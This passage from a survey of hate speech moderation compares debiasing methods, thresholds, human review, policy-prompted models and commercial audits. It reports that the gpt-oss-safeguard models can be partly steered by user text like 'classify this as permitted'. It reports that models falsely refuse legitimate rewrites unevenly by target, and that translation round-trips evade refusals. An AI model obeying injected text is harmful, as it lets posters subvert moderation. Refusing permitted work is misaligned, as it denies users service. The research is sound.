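Deleting the names more than halved the false positives on news articles, but the classifier then missed more hate. The strong penalty also more than halved them, and the classifier missed slightly less hate. That slight improvement may be chance, since the share of hate that unmodified BERT caught varied by about seven percentage points between training runs. But on the Gab posts themselves, the strong penalty seems to have increased false positives, so an operator moderating a site like Gab might prefer the weak one.

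The benefit was smaller for classifiers trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The unmodified classifier wrongly flagged only 8% of 5,000 articles, and the strong penalty reduced this to 5%. Both versions missed about 46% of the hateful sentences.

### Giving counterexamples more weight

Deleting or penalising words requires a list of them. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi avoid this in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) by changing how much each tweet counts during training. Their algorithm looks at every pair of neighbouring words and calculates its bias towards each label:

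bias = total weight of tweets with the pair and the label / total weight of all tweets with the pair

Every tweet starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm then increases some weights so as to minimise

sum over word pairs of (largest bias towards any label) + λ × size of the added weights

where λ prevents the weights from growing too large. Suppose a pair occurs in ten tweets, nine of which are labelled offensive. Its bias towards "offensive" is 0.9. If the one harmless tweet gets a weight of 9, the bias falls to 9/18, or 0.5. During training, a mistake on that tweet then costs nine times as much as before. If all ten tweets were labelled offensive, no choice of weights could reduce the bias, because there would be no counterexample to emphasise.

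Mozafari and colleagues trained BERT on the 2017 dataset with and without the new weights. They ran both versions on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in white-aligned English, as estimated by the Blodgett model. With the weights, the average probability of the label "offensive" fell from 36% to 19% for AAE tweets and from 14% to 11% for white-aligned ones, so the ratio between them fell from 2.5 to 1.8. The ratio for "hate" fell from 2.2 to 1.4, partly because the probability for white-aligned tweets rose.

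On the dataset's own test tweets, the average F1 score over all classes fell from 91 to 86. Mozafari and colleagues attribute this to the test set, which contains the same links between phrases and labels as the training set, so a classifier that uses those links scores higher. That is plausible, but the new classifier may also have missed more abuse. The 20,000 other tweets can't be used to check this because nobody had labelled them for toxicity. A second pair of classifiers, trained on the Waseem and Hovy data combined with Waseem's later dataset, showed a smaller drop in F1, from 81 to 78. The ratio for "sexism" fell only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.6.

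### Training against a dialect detector

Reweighting deals with dialect only indirectly, through word pairs. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov instead try to remove information about dialect from the classifier. Their encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, which a toxicity classifier takes as input. They add an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE.

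Training begins normally, with the encoder and the toxicity classifier learning from the toxicity labels. After that, two steps alternate. In one, the adversary learns to recognise AAE. In the other, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and the toxicity classifier learn to minimise

α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × dialect loss

The dialect loss is smallest when the adversary gives a probability of 0.5, meaning it can only guess. If the adversary is 90% sure that a tweet is in AAE, the encoder has to change its output to make the dialect harder to detect. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so almost all the weight was on hiding the dialect.

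They tested the method on harmless AAE tweets from each dataset and on a separate collection of 20,000 AAE tweets. They assumed the whole collection was harmless because only about 2% of its tweets contained a word from a short list of hate terms. The table shows the percentage of harmless tweets that each classifier wrongly flagged before and after adversarial training.

| Training data | Test tweets | Flagged as abusive or offensive | Flagged as hateful |
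|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Same dataset | 20.9 → 17.7 | 3.2 → 2.6 |
| Founta | Separate collection | 16.4 → 14.3 | 5.0 → 4.5 |
| 2017 dataset | Same dataset | 38.3 → 42.6 | 0.7 → 2.1 |
| 2017 dataset | Separate collection | 23.7 → 24.3 | 0.3 → 0.8 |

The method helped a little with the Founta data but made every figure worse with the 2017 data. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the 2017 test set toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones to measure improvement on. That small sample makes the first figure for this dataset unreliable, but it doesn't explain why the classifier also got worse on 20,000 other tweets. The training data are a likelier cause. When almost every AAE tweet is labelled toxic, a classifier has hardly any examples of harmless AAE to learn from, with or without an adversary.

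The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about ten percentage points, which means that much of the dialect information remained. Reducing it further made the toxicity classifier worse, probably because some of the same words indicate both dialect and toxicity. The study reports no miss rates. For the Founta data, overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3% and the F1 score rose from 66.2 to 66.8, but these overall figures do not rule out more misses in AAE.

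### Why other debiasing methods failed on dialect

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* reports the most thorough negative result. Zhou, Sap and colleagues took methods that had worked on other language tasks and applied them to the Founta dataset, merging "abusive" and "hateful" into a single "toxic" class. They left out adversarial training because Xia and colleagues had reported only small gains from it. All their classifiers used RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT.

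One method was an ensemble. Engineers first train a simple model whose only input is the estimated probability of each dialect, then train the full model together with it. Where the simple model already predicts the label from dialect, the full model gains little by learning the same shortcut. After training, the engineers keep only the full model.

The other methods filtered the training data, keeping a third of the tweets. AFLite trains many simple classifiers and repeatedly drops the tweets that most of them get right, on the theory that such tweets contain shortcuts. Dataset cartography sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones, and can also help find wrong labels. For comparison, the team kept a random third.

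The table shows two tests. One measures the false positive rate on AAE tweets in the Founta test set. The other uses 12,000 tweets without toxicity labels, written by survey participants who had reported their race.

| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | F1, all test tweets | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, unmodified | 16.8% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
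| Ensemble with dialect model | 16.1% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.7 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 92.2 | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.6 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 91.9 | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.6 |
| Ambiguous third | 16.0% | 92.5 | 12.2% | 6.8% | 1.8 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 92.6 | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 91.9 | 16.3% | 8.5% | 1.9 |
| AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 91.6 | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.5 |

The ensemble, the method designed specifically for dialect, had almost no effect. Training on the hard third reduced false positives on AAE by about a fifth, but the ratio between Black and white authors rose slightly. Training on the data selected by AFLite lowered the ratio, but no more than training on a random third of the tweets did, although the AFLite model flagged fewer tweets overall.

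The same methods did better with individual words. An ensemble aimed at swear words reduced the false positive rate on harmless tweets with swearing from 65% to 44%. But the overall F1 score fell from 92.3 to 85.6, and the false positive rate on harmless mentions of minority groups rose from 10% to 14%. Training on the hard third cut the rate for minority mentions to 6% without lowering F1, but hardly changed the rate for swearing. For harmless tweets with slurs, most methods left the rate at 86%, although the test set seems to have contained very few such tweets.

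Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the source of the bias. In tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, shortcuts mostly arise by accident when people write the examples. In toxicity data, they reflect social attitudes, such as the view that AAE is improper English. A method that steers a classifier away from a shortcut works only if the shortcut predicts the wrong label often enough. If annotators labelled friendly AAE tweets toxic, a classifier that relies on dialect will match their labels, and training will reinforce the shortcut.

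### Correcting the labels instead

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried changing the labels. They assumed that an AAE tweet and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same toxicity label. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a toxicity model classified its translation as harmless, they relabeled the tweet as non-toxic. They did this for "Retweet if you fuck with this", which GPT-3 translated as "Retweet if you like this".

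This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. The procedure was crude, but the classifier trained on the new labels had the lowest false positive rate on AAE and the smallest gap between Black and white authors of any method in the experiment, including the more sophisticated ones.

The gain was still small. If Black authors' share of the 12,000 tweets matched their share of the survey participants, they wrote about 1,100 of them, and the fall from 12.6% to 10.6% is about 22 tweets. The ratio of 1.5 is also close to the 1.6 that a random third of the data produced.

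Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes would be doubtful. A translation can also remove an insult along with the dialect, and the new label would then wrongly mark real abuse as non-toxic. The study doesn't report miss rates, which would show whether this happened. Zhou and colleagues warn against using automatic translation in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets. The experiment provides stronger evidence that labels are a large part of the problem than that GPT-3 could correct them.

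### A separate classifier for AAE

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, kept the original labels and added a second classifier specialised for AAE tweets. An ordinary BERT model classifies every tweet first. If it flags a tweet and the Blodgett model gives at least a 60% probability of AAE, the tweet goes to the specialised classifier, whose output is final. The team built this classifier by training BERT further on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, then on the labelled AAE tweets from the hate speech datasets.

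The specialised classifier receives only tweets that the first one has flagged. It can remove flags but not add them, so adding it cannot increase false positives on AAE or reduce misses. The experiment estimates how much false positives fall and misses rise. Halevy and colleagues also merged existing datasets into two larger ones, one with toxicity labels and one with only hate speech labels.

| Data | Toxic or hateful AAE tweets missed: BERT → ensemble | Harmless AAE tweets flagged: BERT → ensemble |
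|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | 0.2% → 0.4% | 30.8% → 26.2% |
| Founta | 0.1% → 1.6% | 22.9% → 18.3% |
| Merged, toxicity | 0.8% → 1.6% | 30.0% → 27.7% |
| Merged, hate speech | 52.4% → 79.5% | 3.5% → 0.8% |

The improvements on the first two datasets were measured on very few tweets. Only about 13 AAE tweets in the 2017 test set and 17 in the Founta test set had a harmless label, so each gain is less than one tweet per training run on average. Halevy and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the 2017 data.

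On the merged hate speech data, the ensemble missed four-fifths of the hateful AAE tweets instead of about half. The test set contained roughly 600 AAE tweets, about 50 of them labelled hateful, so the ensemble missed about 13 more hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 15 fewer non-hateful ones. For other tweets, the miss rate rose only from 53% to 55%. A platform using the ensemble would therefore have removed hateful AAE posts much less often than other hateful posts.

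Halevy and colleagues argue that a higher miss rate can be a good sign, because annotators wrongly labelled many AAE tweets toxic. They checked the 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble got wrong in one run, according to the labels, ten of which were misses. They judged five of these misses harmless, two unclear and three truly toxic, two of which demeaned Black people. They suspect that the specialised classifier had seen too few examples of such abuse. A remedy for speaker bias can thus create target bias, and here both would affect the same community.

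The team also retested the penalty from Kennedy and colleagues, hoping it would teach the classifier to consider the context of reclaimed words. On the merged toxicity data, false positives on AAE rose from 30% to 32% or 39%, depending on how the algorithm measured a word's importance. On the merged hate speech data, the miss rate rose for all tweets, and for those not in AAE it went from 53% to more than 70%. The penalty's benefit for identity terms on Gab therefore did not reliably carry over to dialect on Twitter.

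MinDiff, another penalty, increases the loss when a classifier's scores are distributed differently for AAE and other tweets. On the merged toxicity data, classifiers trained with it had an average F1 score of 0.23, compared with 0.89 for ordinary BERT. Results varied so much between runs that some of these classifiers must have flagged almost everything and others almost nothing. A classifier that does either treats the two dialects almost equally but is useless for moderation.

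### How the methods compare

The figures below come from different datasets and tests, so they show the direction and rough size of each effect rather than a ranking.

| Method | What it requires | Over-blocking | Misses or overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmless examples | Identity terms and neutral text | Gaps between terms 29% smaller | Gaps in misses 16% smaller, AUC unchanged |
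| Delete group names | List of names | News articles flagged: 22% → 10% | Misses: 33% → 40% |
| Strong penalty on group names | List of names | News articles flagged: 22% → 10% | Misses about the same |
| Reweight tweets | Existing labels only | Average "offensive" probability for AAE: 36% → 19% | F1: 91 → 86 |
| Adversary | Dialect estimates | Harmless AAE flagged: 16% → 14% (Founta), 24% → 24% (2017 dataset) | Misses unknown |
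| Keep hard examples | Existing labels only | Harmless AAE flagged: 17% → 14% | F1 about the same, racial gap not reduced |
| Relabel AAE tweets | Dialect estimates and translations | Harmless AAE flagged: 17% → 13% | F1: 92.3 → 91.6, misses unknown |
| Ensemble with AAE classifier | Dialect estimates and AAE text | Harmless AAE flagged: 3.5% → 0.8% | Misses: 52% → 80% |

Adding harmless examples is the best-supported method for reducing bias around identity terms. The experiment had a proper control, and Jigsaw saw a similar improvement when it used the method on Perspective, although both evaluations relied on artificial sentences. No method closed the gap for dialect. Correcting labels looks the most promising because it addresses a known cause of the bias, but none of these experiments tested it with labels from AAE speakers.

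Gains usually shrank or became harder to interpret outside the original dataset. The adversary reduced false positives by 3.3 percentage points on Founta's tweets and by 2.1 on the separate collection. Training on the hard third of the examples helped on Founta's tweets but did not narrow the gap between Black and white authors in other data. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty was an exception, since it helped more on news articles than on the kind of posts used for training. But professional journalists wrote all of those articles, which are very different from replies on a social network.

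### How biased test labels distort the results

All these experiments took their test labels from annotators who may have had the bias that the method was meant to remove, so a real improvement can look like a decline. Suppose 100 AAE tweets in a test set are labeled toxic, but 30 of them are harmless. The original classifier flags all 100 and appears to miss nothing. An improved classifier still flags the 70 abusive tweets but leaves 20 of the harmless ones unflagged, so it appears to miss 20% of the toxic tweets.

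Wrong labels can also make a useless method look good if a study reports only false positives. A classifier that never flags AAE has a false positive rate of zero on AAE, but it also misses all hate speech written in AAE. If false negatives rise, the developers can attribute the increase to wrong labels, and nobody can tell from the test whether they are right.

Comparing how often classifiers flag tweets by Black and white authors avoids relying on biased labels, but it has a similar weakness, because the gap narrows whether the classifier stops flagging harmless tweets or starts missing abuse. The ratios alone from Mozafari and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues therefore cannot establish an improvement.

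A better test would have AAE speakers relabel the tweets on which the old and new classifiers disagree, without knowing which classifier flagged which tweet. This would show which classifier is right more often. To estimate each classifier's error rate, the speakers would also have to label a random sample of tweets on which the classifiers agree, because both could be wrong. Halevy and colleagues' review of 17 tweets was a small step in this direction, but it covered only tweets where the ensemble disagreed with the labels.

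### Debiased language models and newer systems

Some bias may enter a hate speech classifier through the general text that its underlying language model learned from. Mozafari and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the racial gap that remained after reweighting. Removing bias from the language model does not necessarily make a classifier built on it fairer.

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, studied the word embeddings that many older classifiers use. They applied standard techniques for removing gender bias to the embeddings, then trained a classifier to predict people's occupations. The techniques could make the classifier more biased. Prost and colleagues explain that the treated embeddings still contained gender information, which reached the classifier with less noise. A fairly small adjustment to the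 techniques reduced the bias while keeping accuracy high.

Classifying occupations is a different task from detecting toxicity, so the result may not carry over to moderation. Still, it suggests that a lower bias score for a language model is poor evidence of fairer moderation. Developers should measure error rates on the finished classifier, after training it on labelled posts.

The experiments above also used models that are small by today's standards. Larger models handle context much better, as their HateCheck results show, so they may need less help with negation or with harmless mentions of a group. But tests in 2026 still found language models with biases against women and AAE, so the problems these remedies address still exist. The gains measured on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

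An operator can add a penalty or an adversary only if it controls training. It has that control with a model whose weights are available, but usually not with a commercial service. Corrected labels are more widely useful because an operator can use them to fine-tune one model and to test another.

### How often studies report fairness

Most research on hate speech detection does not measure bias in enough detail to judge whether a remedy works. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025 and assessed each against ten quality criteria. According to Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026), only 20 of the 56 studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

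Some of the other 36 studies may have reported fairness in part. Still, a developer choosing among the systems in this literature could often compare their accuracy but not the errors they make for different groups. The review covers hate speech detection in general, not just attempts to reduce bias. It focuses on implicit hate and on different languages, but only 17 of the 56 studies fully addressed implicit hate. More than half used transformers, the type of model that includes BERT, or large language models.

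## Mitigation experiments: thresholds, policy prompts and human review

Customers of a commercial scoring service usually cannot retrain the model, but they can adjust a threshold or send some posts to human reviewers. If the system is a language model with a policy prompt, they can also rewrite the prompt.

### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts in AAE and 1,000 posts in other varieties of English, with 100 hateful posts in each group. The table gives invented error rates.

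| Posts | Threshold | Permitted posts wrongly flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other English | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| AAE | 0.7 | 20% | 10% |
| AAE | 0.8 | 12% | 20% |
| AAE | 0.9 | 5% | 40% |

With a shared threshold of 0.7, the platform wrongly flags AAE posts four times as often as others. Raising the AAE threshold to 0.9 equalises the false positive rates, but the platform then misses twice as large a share of the hate in AAE. A threshold of 0.8 equalises the miss rates but leaves a gap in false positive rates. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents 135 wrong flags and lets through 30 more hateful posts, so under the cost rule the change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 4.5 times as bad as a wrong flag.

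None of these thresholds equalises both error rates, because the classifier is worse at telling hateful from permitted posts in AAE. If the only problem were that it added 0.1 to every AAE score, raising the threshold for AAE posts by 0.1 would remove the gap.

Hardt and colleagues' method can equalise both rates by changing some decisions at random. With the AAE threshold at 0.8, the platform would have to flag about 7.5% of the unflagged posts in other English and release about 2% of the flagged ones. This would raise the false positive rate for posts in other English from 5% to 12% without catching more hate speech or helping AAE speakers.

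Equal precision can also require separate thresholds. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that, for some scores calibrated within each group, a shared threshold equalises precision only if it flags nothing below the highest possible score.

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tested two such adjustments on toxicity classifiers. One was Hardt's method, and the other transformed the scores before applying a threshold. The researchers did not know who had written the comments, so they grouped the comments by whether they mentioned religion, race or gender. The table shows how the score transformation affected a BERT model on online news comments. The gap compares comments that mention the group with comments that don't. It is the difference in either the false positive rate or the share of toxic comments caught, whichever is larger.

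| Comments that mention | Gap before, percentage points | Gap after, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 18 | 8 |
| Muslims | 20 | 11 |
| Jews | 6 | 6 |
| Any race | 10 | 9 |
| Black people | 13 | 11 |
| Any gender | 10 | 5 |
| LGBT people | 15 | 15 |

The adjustment takes seconds or minutes on a laptop, and in one case it halved the gap while reducing accuracy by only 2%. Baldini and colleagues fitted it to broad topics rather than to each group, which may be why the gap for LGBT people did not change. The figures also don't show which of the two error rates improved or whether the other got worse.

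### Objections to group thresholds

A platform usually does not know an author's race or dialect. It can group posts by topic without this information, but that addresses only target bias. To reduce speaker bias, it would have to infer the dialect, and automatic dialect detectors make many mistakes. Suppose a detector recognises 60% of the AAE posts in the example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the hate scores. If the platform applies the threshold of 0.9 to those posts and 0.7 to the rest, it still wrongly flags 11% of permitted AAE posts instead of the intended 5%. People could also imitate AAE to get hateful posts past the higher threshold.

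Another objection is that judging the same score differently because of an author's race is itself unequal treatment, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. Supporters can reply that a shared threshold already treats AAE speakers worse, because it removes more of their harmless posts. This moral argument is reasonable, but it may not satisfy a law against any explicit use of race.

Developers can avoid much of this dispute by using group information only in testing. Baldini and colleagues trained the same models several times from different random starting points. For one large model, balanced accuracy on the HateXplain data stayed between 79% and 80%, while the gap for posts about religion ranged from 11 to 30 percentage points. A developer could pick the run with the smallest gap and then apply one threshold to everyone. The developer would need to confirm that choice on new test data,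 since the smallest gap among many runs is partly due to luck.

### Sending uncertain posts to people

Deferral means leaving the posts a classifier is unsure about to human reviewers. A wider band of uncertain scores prevents more errors but creates more work. Suppose users report 10,000 posts, and the classifier's scores are calibrated:

| Score | Posts | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 0.5% |
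| 0.2 to 0.4 | 400 | 30% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 70% |
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 90% |

The platform removes every unreviewed post that scores above 0.5. If reviewers are always right, the results are as follows.

| Scores sent to reviewers | Reviews | Wrong removals | Misses | Errors prevented per 100 extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 125 | 210 | – |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 80 | 165 | 45 |
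| 0.2 to 0.8 | 800 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 45 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Real reviewers make mistakes, which limits how wide the review band should be. If they got 20% of posts wrong, they would still improve decisions on posts scored between 0.2 and 0.4, where the classifier alone is wrong 30% of the time. For scores above 0.8, the classifier is wrong only 10% of the time, so review would make decisions worse.

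Deferral can also widen the gap between groups, because it corrects only the mistakes that fall inside the band. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10% of permitted AAE posts and 5% of other permitted posts. If 80% of the wrongly removed AAE posts score above the band, compared with 20% of the others, perfect reviewers would reduce the two rates to 8% and 1%. Both groups would be better off, but the gap would grow from five to seven percentage points. This could easily happen, since Perspective gave the harmless sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. To detect such errors, a platform can send a random sample of posts from outside the band to reviewers who know the dialect.

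### What a language model receives, and what happens when the rule changes

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a policy prompt and write out their reasoning, followed by a conclusion. The operator decides what to do with that conclusion. The input has separate slots for system, developer and user messages, in descending order of priority. If the operator puts the policy in a high-priority slot and the post in the user slot, a post containing the words "classify this as permitted" should not override the policy.

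This protection is incomplete. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test of whether user messages could make the models produce a phrase that the system message prohibited. The larger model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test used the models as chatbots, so the rates in moderation may differ.

An edited policy takes effect with the next post, but the model may not apply it well. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

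| System | Average precision, old → new policy | Average recall, old → new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a policy prompt only | 50% → 46% | 50% → 46% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77% → 65% | 77% → 66% |
| CaseLaw | 85% → 83% | 84% → 83% |

Recall here is the share of posts at a given risk level that the system assigns to that level. The fine-tuned model lost much more accuracy than the prompted model when the policy changed, but it was still far more accurate under the new policy, apparently without retraining.

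CaseLaw, the researchers' own system, works by precedent. A specialised model summarises each post, keeping the risky phrases word for word, and the system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its current label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. After a policy change, staff relabel the affected cases instead of retraining the system. The results do not show whether the system's errors affect men and women unequally.

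### Wording, added context and explanations

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of whether a better prompt helps. Chance and Chang used 300 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or a misogynistic one. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the uses were reclaimed. A basic prompt described the task, and a longer one added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

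The definitions raised the F1 score for recognising reclaimed use by 0.11 to 0.27 in four systems, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems beat that, both with the longer prompt. Agreement with the community's labels was worst for the n-word, where it was mostly below chance. These are older models, so newer ones may do better.

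A policy prompt can reduce false positives while increasing false negatives. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the model's average predicted probability of a violation fell for derogatory uses (by 0.06) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13). Much of the gain therefore came from flagging less, which a higher threshold might also have achieved.

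A longer prompt can also reduce misses. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of derogatory terms from Wiktionary (3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek). Software searches a post for these terms. If it finds one, the model receives the post with the term's possible meanings, decides whether this use is derogatory and explains why. A separate prompt without the vocabulary asks whether the post attacks anyone for their identity. The system flags the post if either check does.

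Eighteen people from organisations that work on hate speech and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets to test it. The table compares the general prompt alone with the full system.

| Model and language | Precision | Share of hate caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, English | 93% → 92% | 76% → 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, French | 96% → 96% | 86% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Greek | 76% → 75% | 87% → 92% |
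| Llama-based, English | 87% → 82% | 78% → 82% |
| Llama-based, French | 93% → 92% | 53% → 73% |
| Llama-based, Greek | 85% → 82% | 75% → 86% |

The vocabulary helped most where the general prompt missed a lot of hate. But because either check is enough to flag a post, the vocabulary can only add flags. If the general prompt wrongly flags a reclaimed slur, a correct description of the word in the vocabulary cannot remove the flag. About half of the tweets were hateful, so precision would be much lower on an ordinary platform, where hate is rarer. Liartis and colleagues report results by language rather than by target group, so the effect on bias is unknown.

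The same people rated Claude's explanations at 4.2 out of 5 in English, 4.5 in French and 3.4 in Greek, and mostly complained about irrelevant or excessive detail. Explanations may help users appeal, but they can be formulaic. In Chance and Chang's test, models given definitions repeated the same vocabulary whether they classified a slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Neither experiment tests how asking for an explanation, by itself, affects error rates.

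Prompts can also reduce dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models associated AAE tweets with negative traits. A debiasing prompt helped in most cases, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run. Fine-tuning the models to give AAE and standard English tweets similar scores was more reliable. The experiment measured trait judgements, so it does not show how either remedy would change moderation errors.

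### Re-prompting when a model treats groups differently

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, present FairToT, which looks for unstable treatment of groups and asks the model again only when it finds some. It replaces the group's name in a post with a placeholder, inserts several groups in turn and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate. It then calculates

risk = 0.5 × (variance between groups in this post / 0.25) + 0.5 × (average variance of each group's effect across posts)

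If the risk is at least 0.35, the model receives a second prompt with instructions to confirm that the versions differ only in the group, to judge the message without regard to the group, and to give probabilities no more than 0.02 apart.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo on a dataset of implicit hate, the average variance between groups fell from about 0.12 to 0.00007. The drop mostly shows that the model followed instructions. The second prompt instructs it to vary its answers in a repeating pattern of −0.01, 0 and +0.01, and those three numbers have a variance of 0.00007. Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a model that gave every post a probability of about 0.5 would do equally well on their measures. They evaluated only implicit hate, so the experiment did not test for over-blocking.

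The trigger may also be too insensitive. In the paper's example of bias, a model gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 to versions of a post about Black people, white people and immigrants. The variance between these probabilities adds only about 0.01 to the risk. To reach the threshold of 0.35, the other variance in the formula would have to be about 0.67, but its highest average in the main results is 0.24, so this post would not trigger mitigation. Swapping groups is still a sensible way to find doubtful decisions, and a platform could send those posts to a human reviewer instead of prompting the model to equalise its answers.

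### Open models that follow a supplied policy

In one of OpenAI's internal tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model received several policies at once and had to apply all of them correctly to each text. The larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the larger of the general models they came from. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal equivalent, reached 52.2%. On a public moderation dataset from 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better.

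The evaluation does not show whether these models moderate fairly. Its only bias test, BBQ, checks whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions. The larger model answered 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 87% for its general counterpart, but a model can do well on these questions and still flag harmless AAE. OpenAI does not break down moderation errors by dialect or target group. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a suitable test. It translates sentences that people have labelled for toxicity into different languages and dialects, then checks whether a model's judgement stays the same.

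### Refusals that depend on the target

Sometimes a language model gives no usable answer. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful or offensive posts without the toxicity while keeping the meaning. This is a legitimate request, but the models refused between about 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A rewrite with added moralising also counted as a refusal. For each kind of target, the researchers calculated

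bias ratio = share of refused posts about the target / share of all posts about the target

The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. A ratio of 1.49 means that if 10% of all posts concerned religion, about 15% of the refused posts would.

Safety training teaches models to decline harmful requests, so these gaps suggest that safety training can add its own bias. The study does not prove this, because it does not compare the same models before and after safety training. The models also tended to refuse posts that were more toxic, and the ratios do not adjust for toxicity. Another language model identified the targets and refusals, and its judgements of refusals agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators.

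Translating posts into Chinese, rewriting them and translating them back reduced GPT-4o mini's refusals on HateXplain from 11.8% to 1.1%. Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising unsafe content in that language, so this method could also weaken legitimate safeguards.

Rewriting is a different task from classification, but moderation systems also need a rule for refusals. Uneven refusals lead to over-blocking for some groups if the operator counts a refusal as a flag, and to under-blocking if the operator counts it as permission. Sending refused posts to reviewers avoids both problems but gives the reviewers more work.

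### What is known from deployed systems

OpenAI says that with Safety Reasoner, which it uses in production, it can change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company says it often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing. This account is good evidence that policy prompts are practical on a large scale. But OpenAI's examples are image and video generation, biology and self-harm rather than hate speech on a social network, and the company gives no error rates by group.

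If a social network used small classifiers to choose which posts the slower model examines, as OpenAI does, the slower model could not correct the classifiers' bias in the posts they failed to select. For example, the classifiers might miss coded contempt for disabled people that the slower model could recognize.

The gains from score adjustments, added vocabulary, precedents and FairToT were all measured on stored datasets. CaseLaw's test is closer to real moderation than most because of its posts and moderators' labels, but it still measures agreement with labels, not effects on users. Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy prompt is not enough because moderation also depends on deliberation, appeals and a community's values. None of these benchmarks lets users explain their posts.

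## Audits of commercial moderation services

Outsiders can test a commercial scoring service by sending it labelled texts and counting the errors. These audits are the main public evidence on the products that websites use. Many test Perspective, which was free and better documented than its competitors.

### Five services on the same texts

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, by sending more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Of their four datasets, Civil Comments (long comments from news sites) and HateXplain (short social media posts) contain mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain mostly implicit hate. People wrote the posts in SBIC, while a language model generated most of the sentences in ToxiGen.

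Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful or toxic texts missed.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7%, 52% | 13%, 25% | 8%, 8% | 44%, 20% |
| Google | 39%, 36% | 50%, 22% | 58%, 2% | 77%, 4% |
| Microsoft | 16%, 64% | 32%, 42% | 20%, 28% | 61%, 10% |
| OpenAI | – | 9%, 53% | 17%, 26% | 41%, 9% |
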